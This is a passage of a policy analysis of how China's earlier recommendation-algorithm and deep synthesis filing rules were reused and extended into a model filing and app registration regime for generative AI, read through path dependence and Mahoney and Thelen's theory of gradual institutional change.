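# How Earlier Algorithm Rules Shape the Regulation of Frontier AI

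## Layering, path dependence and the two claims to be tested

Several governments wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before they wrote rules for large AI models, and they built parts of the later rules from the earlier ones. China is the clearest example. In March 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that leads on AI rules there, opened an algorithm registry where providers file descriptions of their algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, explained in December 2022 that the CAC had created the registry for recommendation algorithms, which pick and rank what each user sees in a news feed, video app or online shop.

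In July 2023 the CAC and several ministries issued interim rules for generative AI. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to follow the filing procedure in the recommendation rules. ChinaTalk's essay *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* treats this as continuity, with the regulator applying an existing tool to something new. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, entered the registry under a rule on deepfakes that came after the recommendation rules and before the generative AI rules.

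So a form for news feeds became part of the entry procedure for chatbots, and it is not obvious whether that was good. The CAC already had a portal, and companies that knew how to file, before any Chinese chatbot opened to the public. But a recommendation algorithm chooses among items that others made, while the model behind a chatbot writes new text on almost any subject, and other firms can put it into products that its developer never sees. So an official may learn a good deal about a recommendation algorithm from a short filing, but rather little about a chatbot's model.

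A model of the second sort is a general-purpose model: an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These are the main rules in the sequence, earlier and later:

- 2019: California and Texas pass laws against some deceptive deepfakes of election candidates.
- December 2021: China issues its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022.
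- October 2022: the European Union adopts the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that includes duties on recommender systems.
- November 2022: China issues its rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for content that algorithms generate or alter, including deepfakes.
- July 2023: China issues its interim rules on generative AI.
- June 2024: the European Union adopts the AI Act, with a chapter on general-purpose models that the first draft of 2021 lacked.
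- March 2025: China issues rules on labels for AI-generated content.
- September 2025: California enacts a transparency law for developers of frontier AI.

Most writers on AI rules describe this sequence without any theory of how rules change. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan traces how the first two Chinese regulations created the registry and then amended it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the recommendation rules, the deep synthesis rules and the draft rules on generative AI all required a filing there. The few works that use the theory apply it to other questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses it to warn that investment in AI infrastructure may become hard to undo. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the European, Indian, American and Chinese regimes path-dependent, with each reproducing its own constitutional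 tradition. This is too broad to help explain the registry's role, since a party-state tradition would have shaped Chinese chatbot rules even if the CAC had never built a registry. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) comes closer. It attributes European AI law more to the region's regulatory history and search for stability than to a concern for rights, but it covers centuries rather than the steps from one statute to the next. Applying the theory to algorithm rules, as this report does below, is therefore partly new, and the evidence may or may not support the interpretation.

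### Path dependence and increasing returns

The theory comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains present rules by the order in which people made earlier ones and by who gained from them. Its best-known term, path dependence, has two senses. The loose sense is only that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, finds this "not very helpful". The criticism is fair, since any reuse of an old rule would qualify. He prefers a narrower sense, taken from the political scientist Margaret Levi, in which an early choice becomes harder to reverse as people and organisations build on it. Levi compares this to climbing a tree, where the climber can clamber back from one branch to another but tends to follow the branch where she began.

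The economist Brian Arthur had worked out why the cost should rise. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, reprint his example, in which the payoff from each of two technologies depends on how many people have already adopted it. Some of the figures:

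| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person to choose between technologies A and B gets 10 from A and 4 from B, and takes A. Each adoption makes A slightly better, while B, which nobody has tried, is still worth 4. A is worth 11 after ten people have chosen it and 20 after a hundred, so nobody ever has a reason to pick B. Yet the two technologies would be equally good at thirty adoptions, where both are worth 13, and beyond that point B would be better. With a hundred users, B would be worth 34. A run of individually sensible choices has led a large group to the worse option. The subsidy needed to change course has also grown, from just over 6 for the first adopter to more than 16 for the next one after a hundred adoptions of A.

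Accident can decide which technology gets the early lead. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to keep to one side, the rest follow, and a dog running into the road at the right moment might determine which side that is.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the sharpest critics of this work, think the payoff table proves much less than it seems to. If somebody owned technology B, they say, the owner would pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money later, because a hundred users of B create more wealth than a hundred users of A. Adopters who expected a large crowd would also see that B was better and choose it from the start. (They put the crossover at thirty adoptions if everyone shares in later improvements, and at fifty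 if each adopter keeps the payoff of the day she chose. Adding up the payoffs for the second case gives about sixty. A shared filing system is closer to the first, since early filers also gain when the portal gets better.)

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, also separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have had it, but did not get it. They accept that the first two are widespread but doubt that the third is common in markets.

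They concede that their case is weaker outside markets, because a poor arrangement may last a long time when nobody owns the alternatives and no voluntary deal is possible. For example, nobody can patent a better licensing regime and pay a regulator to try it. Pierson builds on this point.

Pierson then applies the idea to politics. Arthur had named four conditions that make payoffs rise with use, and Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, argues that institutions tend to meet all four. They cost a lot to set up but little to reuse, people get better at using them, each user gains when others use the same thing, and people back whatever they expect to last. In a filing system, for example, the regulator would pay for a portal once, reviewers would get quicker with practice, companies would arrange their records around one form, and lawyers would learn the form because they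 expect it to stay.

Pierson argues that a path is also harder to reverse in politics than in a market. Officials can use their authority to change the rules in ways that give them more of it. Rival institutions are seldom ready to replace a bad one. There is no price to show that a policy is failing, politicians have short time horizons, and the procedures for changing a law usually favour the law as it stands. The missing price matters a great deal for AI because the harm that a filing prevented is very hard to observe.

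The claim is narrow enough to test. If the CAC reused its registry in 2023 merely because it already existed, history mattered only in the loose sense. Path dependence in Pierson's sense requires evidence that the registry had become harder to abandon than it was in 2021.

### Four kinds of gradual change

Path dependence explains well why rules persist and less well how they change. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, complain that their own school has tended to leave change to shocks from outside. They look instead at the space between a rule and its application, where officials, courts and the people under the rule argue over what it means. Rules can never be precise enough for every case, and their authors cannot foresee every case, so there is always some such space. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of change:

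- Layering adds new rules on top of or beside old ones without removing the old ones. Social democrats across Europe kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but they could not stop them adding voluntary pensions alongside.
- Conversion uses an existing rule or body for a new purpose while its text stays largely the same. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders gradually turned it into a broad community organisation.
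- Drift changes a rule's effect because the world changes and the rule does not. As the Japanese moved to the cities, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with them, and the same electoral map came to favour the countryside.
- Displacement removes old rules and puts new ones in their place. It can be slow: market institutions in China and Cuba have drawn people away from the state-run arrangements they compete with.

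Which kind occurs depends, they propose, on two things. One is whether defenders of the present arrangement can block a change; political scientists call anyone with that power a veto player. The other is how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Together these make a grid:

| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
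| Strong veto players | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto players | Displacement | Conversion |

Where veto players are strong and the text is tight, reformers can neither repeal the rule nor bend it, so they add to it, because defenders who can protect the old text often cannot block additions. Where veto players are strong and the text is loose, nobody can replace the rule, but it can become less effective through neglect, because keeping an old rule effective takes active work. Where veto players are weak and the text is tight, reformers cannot reinterpret the rule, but nothing stops them from replacing it. Where veto players are weak and the text is loose, the people in charge can put the rule to a new use, so replacing it is not worth the trouble.

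The grid gives a prediction for each of the two regulators with the longest record. The CAC issues these rules as a government department, jointly with ministries and without a legislative vote. Its main legal test, the phrase about public opinion and social mobilization, gives officials wide discretion. With weak veto players and wide discretion, the grid predicts conversion, in which the CAC keeps its old instruments and applies them to new objects.

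That reading depends on how one counts the ministries that sign alongside the CAC. If any of them can block a new text, veto players are strong and the grid predicts drift, in which the old registry stays in force while the technology outgrows it. The framework also fits China awkwardly, because in many of Mahoney and Thelen's examples one actor designs an institution and another redirects it, whereas in China the CAC does both.

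In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of member states must both agree to it. Each has reasons to protect what it won last time. EU regulations also tend to define their categories at length, which leaves officials less discretion. With strong veto players and little discretion, the expected outcome is layering, in which new chapters and laws are added beside the old ones, which stay intact. Drift is expected instead where an EU provision is loosely worded and nobody reopens it, and displacement should be rare.

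### Objections to the theory

Giovanni Capoccia, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks this way of explaining change gives too much weight to the people who make the changes. If they can always reinterpret a rule, add to it or let it decay, the rule itself seems to have no effect. In *When do institutions “bite”?*, he accepts that gradual change from within is common, and the evidence suggests that abrupt change from outside is too. He thinks explaining when an institution constrains the people around it, and when it gives way to them, matters more than settling which kind of change is more typical.

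His objection has some force in the case of AI. ChatGPT was an outside shock that reached Brussels and Beijing within the same few weeks. Neither pressure inside the registry nor disputes over the meaning of the recommendation rules produced it, so a theory of purely internal change could not explain the main event. The earlier rules could, however, affect the response to it.

Capoccia names two ways in which existing institutions resist pressure. First, people become so used to existing categories that departing from them looks improper or does not occur to anyone. Second, incumbents who control when reform comes up can wait until the public has lost interest. Either could affect AI rules. If officials, lawyers and companies have spent years thinking of an algorithm as part of a service that the public uses, a proposal to examine a model that the public cannot yet use would sound strange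 to them, whatever its merits. A regulator that can put off a revision for two years also has considerable influence over the outcome, because the technology changes every few months.

Another complaint, made by Pierson, is that scholars use "path dependence" without much care over what they mean. Capoccia similarly thinks that disputes over whether a gradual change is minor or transformative can come down to the observer's perspective. Layering and drift are also metaphors, and writers who want to find them usually will.

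Mahoney and Thelen offer a partial remedy with four yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the old rules were removed, whether they were neglected, whether their effect or application changed, and whether new rules were introduced. Layering needs a new rule and an old one still in place, while conversion needs only a changed use of an old rule. These questions still leave room for dispute. Article 17 is layering if one classifies the rulebook, because it belongs to a new rule that left the recommendation rules in place. If one classifies the registry, the same article looks like conversion, because it gives an old procedure a new purpose. One has to decide which to classify before looking at the result.

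### The capacity argument and the misfit argument

The practical question is whether the earlier rules helped, and there are two rival answers. According to the capacity argument, earlier algorithm rules left staff, tools and routines that make competent oversight of frontier AI possible sooner. Carnegie's 2022 account of the registry pointed in this direction, describing the CAC's work as an early experiment in building regulatory tools, with lessons for other countries. According to the misfit argument, those rules fixed categories that do not suit general-purpose models and are hard to change.

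The capacity and misfit arguments both start from increasing returns, so they are easy to confuse. The capacity argument is about the left-hand end of Arthur's table, where the familiar option yields 10 and the new one yields 4. The misfit argument is about the right-hand end, where the familiar option yields 20 and the new one would have yielded 34. Both arguments can be true of the same regulator at different dates, and both can be false if the earlier rules turn out to have had little influence on the later ones.

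The capacity argument depends on whether regulators' skills transfer to frontier AI. An official who has read a thousand filings about ranking systems knows how companies describe their products and where they tend to be vague. It is much less clear that she knows how to find out whether a model can help somebody write malware. The misfit argument depends on how hard the categories are to change. If a regulator can redefine its terms in a few months, an ill-fitting category is only a minor problem.

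The misfit argument also has a modest and an ambitious version, which Liebowitz and Margolis's degrees of path dependence help distinguish. The modest version says that the categories were reasonable in 2021 but look wrong now, which is second-degree path dependence. The ambitious version says that legislators knew of a better design, could have adopted it and kept the old one, which is third-degree. Only the ambitious version is a criticism of the regulator, and it needs evidence that the better design was available when legislators chose.

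Reuse alone does not show which argument is right, because reuse is normal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 bodies with a part in governing general-purpose AI. Four in five existed before they received that task, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven of the jurisdictions had set up an AI safety institute or equivalent, but none of these institutes had the duty of monitoring breaches of the rules on prohibited AI. That duty went to courts, police forces, market surveillance authorities and similar bodies. The bodies that know most about testing models therefore often have no enforcement power, and the bodies with that power were created for other purposes, which is consistent with either argument.

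What would separate them is more specific:

| Evidence | Favours the capacity argument if | Favours the misfit argument if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reused text | Companies can comply quickly because they already know the terms | The terms leave out features that matter in general-purpose models |
| Reused staff | Officials bring skills that work on models | Officials go on asking the questions they already know |
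| Time to a binding rule | Places with earlier rules bind developers sooner than similar places without them | Places without earlier rules are as quick, or old rules delay new ones |
| What gets tested | Tests widen to harms that the earlier rules never covered | Tests stay with the concerns of the earlier rules |
| What escapes | Few important models or uses fall outside the rules | Powerful models fall outside because they do not match an old category |

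Reused text is the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest, since copying a definition takes little effort and shows nothing about the competence of the person who enforces it. Reused staff would be much better evidence, but it is hard to find because regulators rarely publish who reviews what. Carnegie noted that the full details of the Chinese registry were not public.

Time to a binding rule is a seriously flawed test of whether earlier algorithm rules speed up later regulation. The grid explains China's reuse of its registry partly by the weakness of veto players, but weak veto players also let a government issue rules quickly, with or without a registry. China could therefore have been fast for reasons unrelated to its earlier algorithm rules. The European Union, which had adopted duties on recommender systems in 2022, could have been slower because a law there needs the agreement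 of more parties. A fair comparison would need two jurisdictions with similar politics, only one of which had regulated algorithms before. China, the European Union and the United States differ in too many ways for that.

The remaining questions, what gets tested and what escapes, are the most informative about fit and can be studied within a single jurisdiction. The Carnegie Endowment judged that control of information was a central aim of China's recommendation rules, deep synthesis rules and draft rules on generative AI. If Chinese officials test chatbots mainly for forbidden political content, the old concern has carried over along with the old form. If they also test for help with cyberattacks or weapons, which rules for news feeds had no reason to mention, the misfit argument is much weaker.

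## How China's algorithm registry was reused for large language models

The algorithm registry goes back to a dispute over a news app. ByteDance launched Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, using an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December of that year, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and did not want to teach its users values. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that editors at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied on 23 December that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an era of algorithms.

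In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms three days in a row. The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers that December, and two days later the company replaced its default feed of social news with a channel of news that suited the party. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, for jokes and memes.

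Sheehan thinks the party's main objection to news apps like Toutiao was that software chose the stories, although vulgar content, copyright infringement and misleading medical advertisements were also real problems. Since 1949 the party had largely decided which news the public saw, and when a newspaper or website featured the wrong story, there was always a person to blame. A registry partly addresses this complaint by tying each algorithm to a named company that has to describe it, but it does not change what the algorithm picks.

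The CAC could have taken the idea for the registry from several places. Chinese authorities have long kept filing systems (*beian*) for things as different as construction projects, books and the colour of cars, and the CAC had started one for blockchains in 2019. A legal academic, Liu Deliang, called for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. While the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rules, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies used. The registry was thus already a reuse of the older filing system, which was explicitly a record and not a licence. That difference became important in 2023.

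### The filing duty in the recommendation rules

The CAC published a draft of the recommendation rules in August 2021 and the final text on 31 December. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is a translation of the final text. Most of the 35 articles concern content, users' rights and business practices. Article 24 requires providers to file if their services meet the public-opinion trigger, the same test that Article 17 later applied to chatbots. They must submit their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to make public.

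Providers have ten working days after a service opens to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An algorithm could therefore be ranking news for millions of people before the CAC receives the filing.

Article 25 required the CAC to accept a filing and issue a number within 30 working days if the papers were complete, or to refuse it within that time and give the reason if they were not. Incomplete papers were the only ground for refusal, so an official who thought an algorithm harmful could not use the filing procedure to stop it. A company that failed to file, and then refused to correct the omission, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a temporary suspension of updates.

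The rules treat filing and assessment as separate duties, and only assessment involves any judgement about the algorithm. Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment under other state regulations, and Article 28 allows the CAC and its partner agencies to conduct their own assessments and set a deadline for corrections. Article 2 already included "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms among the technologies covered.

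The Cyberspace Administration of China published the first thirty filings in August 2022, five months after the registry opened. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that they contained almost no information. For example, the social network Weibo said it ranked trending searches by adding up their search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed.

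The unpublished part of a filing was more detailed. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies had to name every dataset behind the algorithm, whether open-source or their own, state whether it used biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a PDF. They did not have to hand over code. Companies filed separately for each algorithm, so a company with one app might need several filings. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, knew of companies that had made more than five for a single app, covering functions such as personalised recommendation and content filtering.

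### The same duty in two later rules

While the registry was opening, the CAC was already drafting its rules on deep synthesis. It signed the final text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new rules repeated the filing and assessment duties almost unchanged and extended them to companies that supply the technology for other companies' services. The CAC gave these "technical support" firms their own registration process in the portal. ChinaTalk noted, for instance, that Baidu has filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of its consumer app and website and once as the technical supporter of products for business clients.

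This small amendment made the registry somewhat better suited to general-purpose models. The recommendation rules dealt with companies that served users directly. The deep synthesis rules extended the registry to companies whose algorithms work inside other companies' products, and the CAC made this change before any Chinese chatbot had opened to the public.

The deep synthesis rules covered text generation, so they technically covered chatbots, but CAC officials thought them inadequate. Sheehan explained that the officials had written the rules with deepfakes in mind, and that the main remedy, a label, is less useful for text than for a fake video. The rules also applied only to online services, which left out generative AI that worked offline. The officials therefore drafted a third set of rules for nearly the same products and again kept the filing requirement.

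| Rules | Draft | Final text | Agencies that signed | Filing duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 4 | Creates the registry; file within ten working days of launch |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 3 | Same duty, extended to firms that supply the technology |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 7 | Follow the filing procedure in the recommendation rules |

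Article 17 of the generative AI measures, a single sentence, requires chatbot providers to file under the earlier recommendation rules and to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". It does not mention filing a model as distinct from an algorithm, official tests, or waiting for a response before launch. A lawyer who read only the published rules in July 2023 would have concluded that a chatbot needed the same paperwork as a news feed, filed within ten working days of launch.

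The older rules were already affecting generative AI services before the generative AI measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before that date, the operator of a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023), reproduces the operator's explanation to developers. The operator told them that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

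### The second filing

In practice chatbots did not get the same treatment as news feeds. ChinaTalk interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process, between April and June 2024, and found that they spoke of a "dual registration system". Companies still made the old algorithm filing, which the lawyers considered fairly easy and largely a formality. Providers of chatbots, image generators and other generative AI for the public then went through another procedure, the model filing, which was much harder. The steps, as far as the lawyers' accounts agree, are these:

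1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing in the portal. For many products the matter ends there.
2. For a generative AI product open to the public, the company prepares a second set of papers. These include a security self-assessment, the service agreement for users, the rules its staff follow in labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts, so that the provincial office of the CAC can use the model before the public can.
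4. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, question the model. If they dislike its behaviour, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. There may be several rounds.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office publishes the filing, and the national CAC adds it to a list on its website, separate from the algorithm registry.

The lawyers disagreed about whether companies started the model filing themselves or whether it always began with a request from the CAC after the algorithm filing. Some had seen provincial officials run their own tests, while others believed that the provinces only forwarded documents to Beijing. ChinaTalk suspects that practice differs by province, which seems likely because officials were still working out the procedure. The procedure may also have changed within a few months.

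No published rule had created any of this. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Some of the formalities have followed. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body issued a draft standard for the tests that a model must pass. A national standard for the security of generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Local governments now explain the model filing openly to companies. The Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes it as a procedure that runs from the provincial CAC up to the national one. But the guide cites as the procedure's legal basis a sentence from Article 17 that mentions only the algorithm filing.

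The stricter review also drew on a security assessment for new technologies and applications that dated from 2018 and involved the police as well as the CAC. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures referred to this assessment, and that summer, according to ChinaTalk, some lawyers called the new model review "security assessment 2.0". This arrangement was temporary, and the CAC soon ran the review alone. But the history suggests that the registry contributed less to the model filing than Article 17 implies, because the idea that officials should examine a new service themselves predates the registry. The registry provided the legal reference, the portal and some familiarity between officials and companies.

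### App registration

The CAC has since added a lighter procedure for products built on someone else's model. If a company's app calls a model that has already been through the model filing, through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or in some other way, the company registers the app with the local CAC office instead of filing the model again.

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | App registration |
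| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who does it | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services that meet the public-opinion trigger | Providers of public generative AI services that meet the trigger | Providers of public products that call a filed model and meet the trigger |
| Where | The online portal | Provincial CAC, then national CAC | Local CAC |
| Legal basis | Article 24 of the recommendation rules | Article 17 of the generative AI measures | The generative AI measures and "related requirements" |

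Companies must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on its product page. Letting apps rely on the underlying model's filing avoids a lot of duplicated testing, since a hundred shopping assistants built on one model would otherwise need a hundred model filings. This approach assumes that officials need to check the underlying model's behaviour more closely than whatever the app's developer adds.

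### Registration or licence?

Two specialists on Chinese AI policy described the system in nearly opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in ChinaTalk, said lawyers had observed that many AI firms "are now merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

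The disagreement matters for frontier AI because a licence lets officials stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, while a register lets them see which models exist. If Chinese officials already have licensing power, they could use it to address other dangers without a new law.

The interviews support Sheehan on the model filing. Officials get access before launch and can keep a product off the market, and companies wait. The lawyers describe the algorithm filing as a formality, which is closer to Zhang's account, so some of the disagreement may come from using the word "filing" for two procedures. Zhang was also describing a relaxation, in which firms that once needed a licence "now" only register with a local office. That sounds a lot like app registration, or an early version of it. Nobody quoted by ChinaTalk makes this connection, so it is a guess, but it would mean that both writers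 were right about different companies.

Lawyers writing for foreign clients have mostly adopted the stricter reading. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* describes a "dual-filing process" for Chinese developers in which approval is essentially tied to localised data, algorithms and models, and the requirements influence a model's architecture, training data and post-launch controls. Only a company based in China can make the algorithm filing, which is a considerable barrier for foreign models.

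The model filing is still worse for companies than an ordinary licence in one respect, because they may not receive a formal refusal that they can read and perhaps challenge. One lawyer told ChinaTalk that it is not really possible to fail the model filing, because a company whose model does badly adjusts it and tries again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time. Under Article 25 of the recommendation rules, they would have received a filing number or a written reason for refusal within 30 working days.

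It is unclear how officials reconcile the long waits with that deadline. They might regard the papers as incomplete until the tests go well, or they might rely on the other half of Article 17, the security assessment, for which the sentence sets no time limit. Chinese legal scholars disagree about the legal nature of even the simpler algorithm filing. In a study of the recommendation rules, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, 刘 (2025) finds that these disputes have hindered the filing's implementation and proposes treating it as a factual act, in which the state records something without granting permission. That description fits the algorithm filing fairly well, but not the process for chatbots.

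### Counts, waiting times and refusals

By August 2024, about a year after the generative AI measures took effect, 190 models had completed the model filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the latest figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in its 20 November notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, the CAC added 133 services and its local offices added 224 apps.

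The CAC accepted roughly 16 models a month in the first year, an average of about 40 a month from then until October 2026, and 66 a month in the last two months of that period. Apps account for 43% of all entries but 63% of new entries, so a growing share of products reaches the public by the light route.

The September and October filings also include three services that run on mobile phones and one "human-like interactive" service, a category that did not exist a year earlier. The CAC and four other agencies issued measures for AI companions and similar products on 10 April 2026, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. By including such a service among the model filings, the CAC has extended the same procedure again.

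There is much less evidence on waiting times. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies waited several months for approval in the early period, and that others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. Several months is well beyond the 30 working days in the recommendation rules. But neither figure is an average, and the CAC's notice doesn't include application dates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a typical model takes or whether the wait has shortened.

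The CAC had a backlog of filings in 2024. A lawyer told ChinaTalk that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering risk categories, so that only the riskier models would need the full review. This account was plausible, since the CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with the applications. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process for large models and reduce its cost to companies.

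App registration relieves the same pressure but sorts products by whether they call a filed model. Officials can check this easily, but it is only loosely related to risk. A medical adviser built on a filed model goes through the lighter procedure, while a new model that writes greeting cards may need the full one.

The CAC does not publish refusals. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% did not necessarily fail. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Companies that gave up before filing, or that are still in the retesting rounds, do not appear in any count. The counts therefore show that the procedure can handle a large and growing number of models, but not how strict it is, since faster acceptance could come from better-prepared companies,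 more experienced officials or easier tests.

### The registry as scaffolding

Sheehan made the best-known argument for the registry's usefulness in his 2023 paper, which described reusable tools of this kind as "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later regulation easier to build. Ministries can put a standard form of disclosure into a new rule and refine it as they go, while their officials build up know-how. In June 2026 Sheehan repeated the idea with more confidence. He described a series of narrow regulations, each of which adopted and refined the tools of earlier ones, and credited years of meetings with companies for making enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

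The urgency ChatGPT created is a likelier reason for the speed of China's 2023 generative AI measures than the existing algorithm registry, which the capacity argument would credit. The CAC had also just finished a rule on almost the same products, which helped. The time from draft to final text is a rough check on the registry's effect. The recommendation rules, which had no registry to build on, took four months. The deep synthesis rules, the first to reuse the registry, took ten, and the generative AI measures took three. If an existing registry made rules quicker to finish, the deep synthesis rules should have taken less time than the recommendation rules, but they took more than twice as long.

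This check is not entirely fair to Sheehan, who was describing how hard it is to build a rule, not how long the consultation took. Drafting Article 17 probably did take very little effort, but the filing clause was never the difficult part of the generative AI measures. Companies and scholars objected to the draft's requirement that training data and output be "true and accurate", and the registry did not resolve those objections.

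The argument about know-how is stronger, but officials had been meeting companies about their algorithms for only about a year when the generative AI measures came out. At the first meetings, in 2022, ByteDance's staff had to fall back on metaphors and simplified language. Most of the experience that Sheehan describes, with test procedures and their results, must have come from the model filing itself. The registry still helped by bringing officials and companies together earlier than they would otherwise have met, but this benefit is smaller than the scaffolding metaphor suggests.

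### Layering or conversion

By Mahoney and Thelen's four questions, the reuse of the algorithm filing was both layering and conversion. It was layering because the CAC added new procedures beside the filing, and conversion because the CAC changed what a filing does without changing the text of Article 24 or Article 25. Nobody removed or neglected the filing, and companies still begin with it.

Officials first converted an existing filing procedure to a new use. The procedure was meant for keeping records, but in mid-2023 they began to withhold acceptance to make companies change their models. Sheehan describes this stage as an informal back-and-forth between companies and regulators. The practice then gained its own documents, list and technical standard, as well as a lighter version for apps. By 2026 it was a separate layer, and the original algorithm filing had largely gone back to being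 the simple record that the CAC designed in 2021.

The grid predicted conversion where veto players are weak and the regulator has wide discretion, and that was right for 2023. It does not explain the layer added afterward, since there is no sign that anyone was defending the algorithm filing. The CAC presumably kept the filing because there were still recommendation algorithms to register and the portal cost little to run.

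Veto players were also stronger at some stages than at others. The CAC published each draft alone and then brought in other agencies, which sometimes wanted changes. A ban on using algorithms for unfair competition entered the recommendation rules when the market regulator signed them. The generative AI measures went from one issuing agency to seven, and the final version was considerably milder than the draft. The CAC needed no other agency's signature for the model filing, because the filing was not in the text. So the CAC had to compromise over the wording but was then free to apply it strictly. The conversion occurred where the CAC acted alone, which fits the reasoning behind the grid better than a single score for China does.

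This is path dependence in Pierson's sense only if leaving the path has become harder. In the summer of 2023 leaving was easy. The registry was sixteen months old, and the CAC built a second procedure beside it within weeks. Leaving is harder in 2026, though this applies mostly to the model filing and app registration. Companies have put filing or registration numbers in their apps, and provincial offices have staff and routines for issuing them. Other firms have begun to build on the system. Apple has added a page to its developer portal where companies declare their generative AI filings for apps sold in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). New apps must supply the information when they are submitted, and existing ones have until 31 January 2027.

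## What the Chinese filing rules reach and what they miss

A Chinese AI app has a filing number because it met the public-opinion trigger, the test of whether a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The CAC wrote the trigger before the registry existed, with news sites and social media in mind. If the misfit argument is right about China, the trigger or the categories around it should leave out important models or uses.

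### The origin of the public-opinion trigger

An early version of the trigger appears in October 2017 rules for online news providers, translated in *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. A news provider that added a function with "social mobilization capabilities" had to assess the function's security and then ask the CAC for its own assessment, which officials had to finish within 45 working days. If they found risks that the provider's safeguards did not cover, the provider could not use the function until it had fixed them. This process was stricter than the algorithm filing that the CAC designed four years later.

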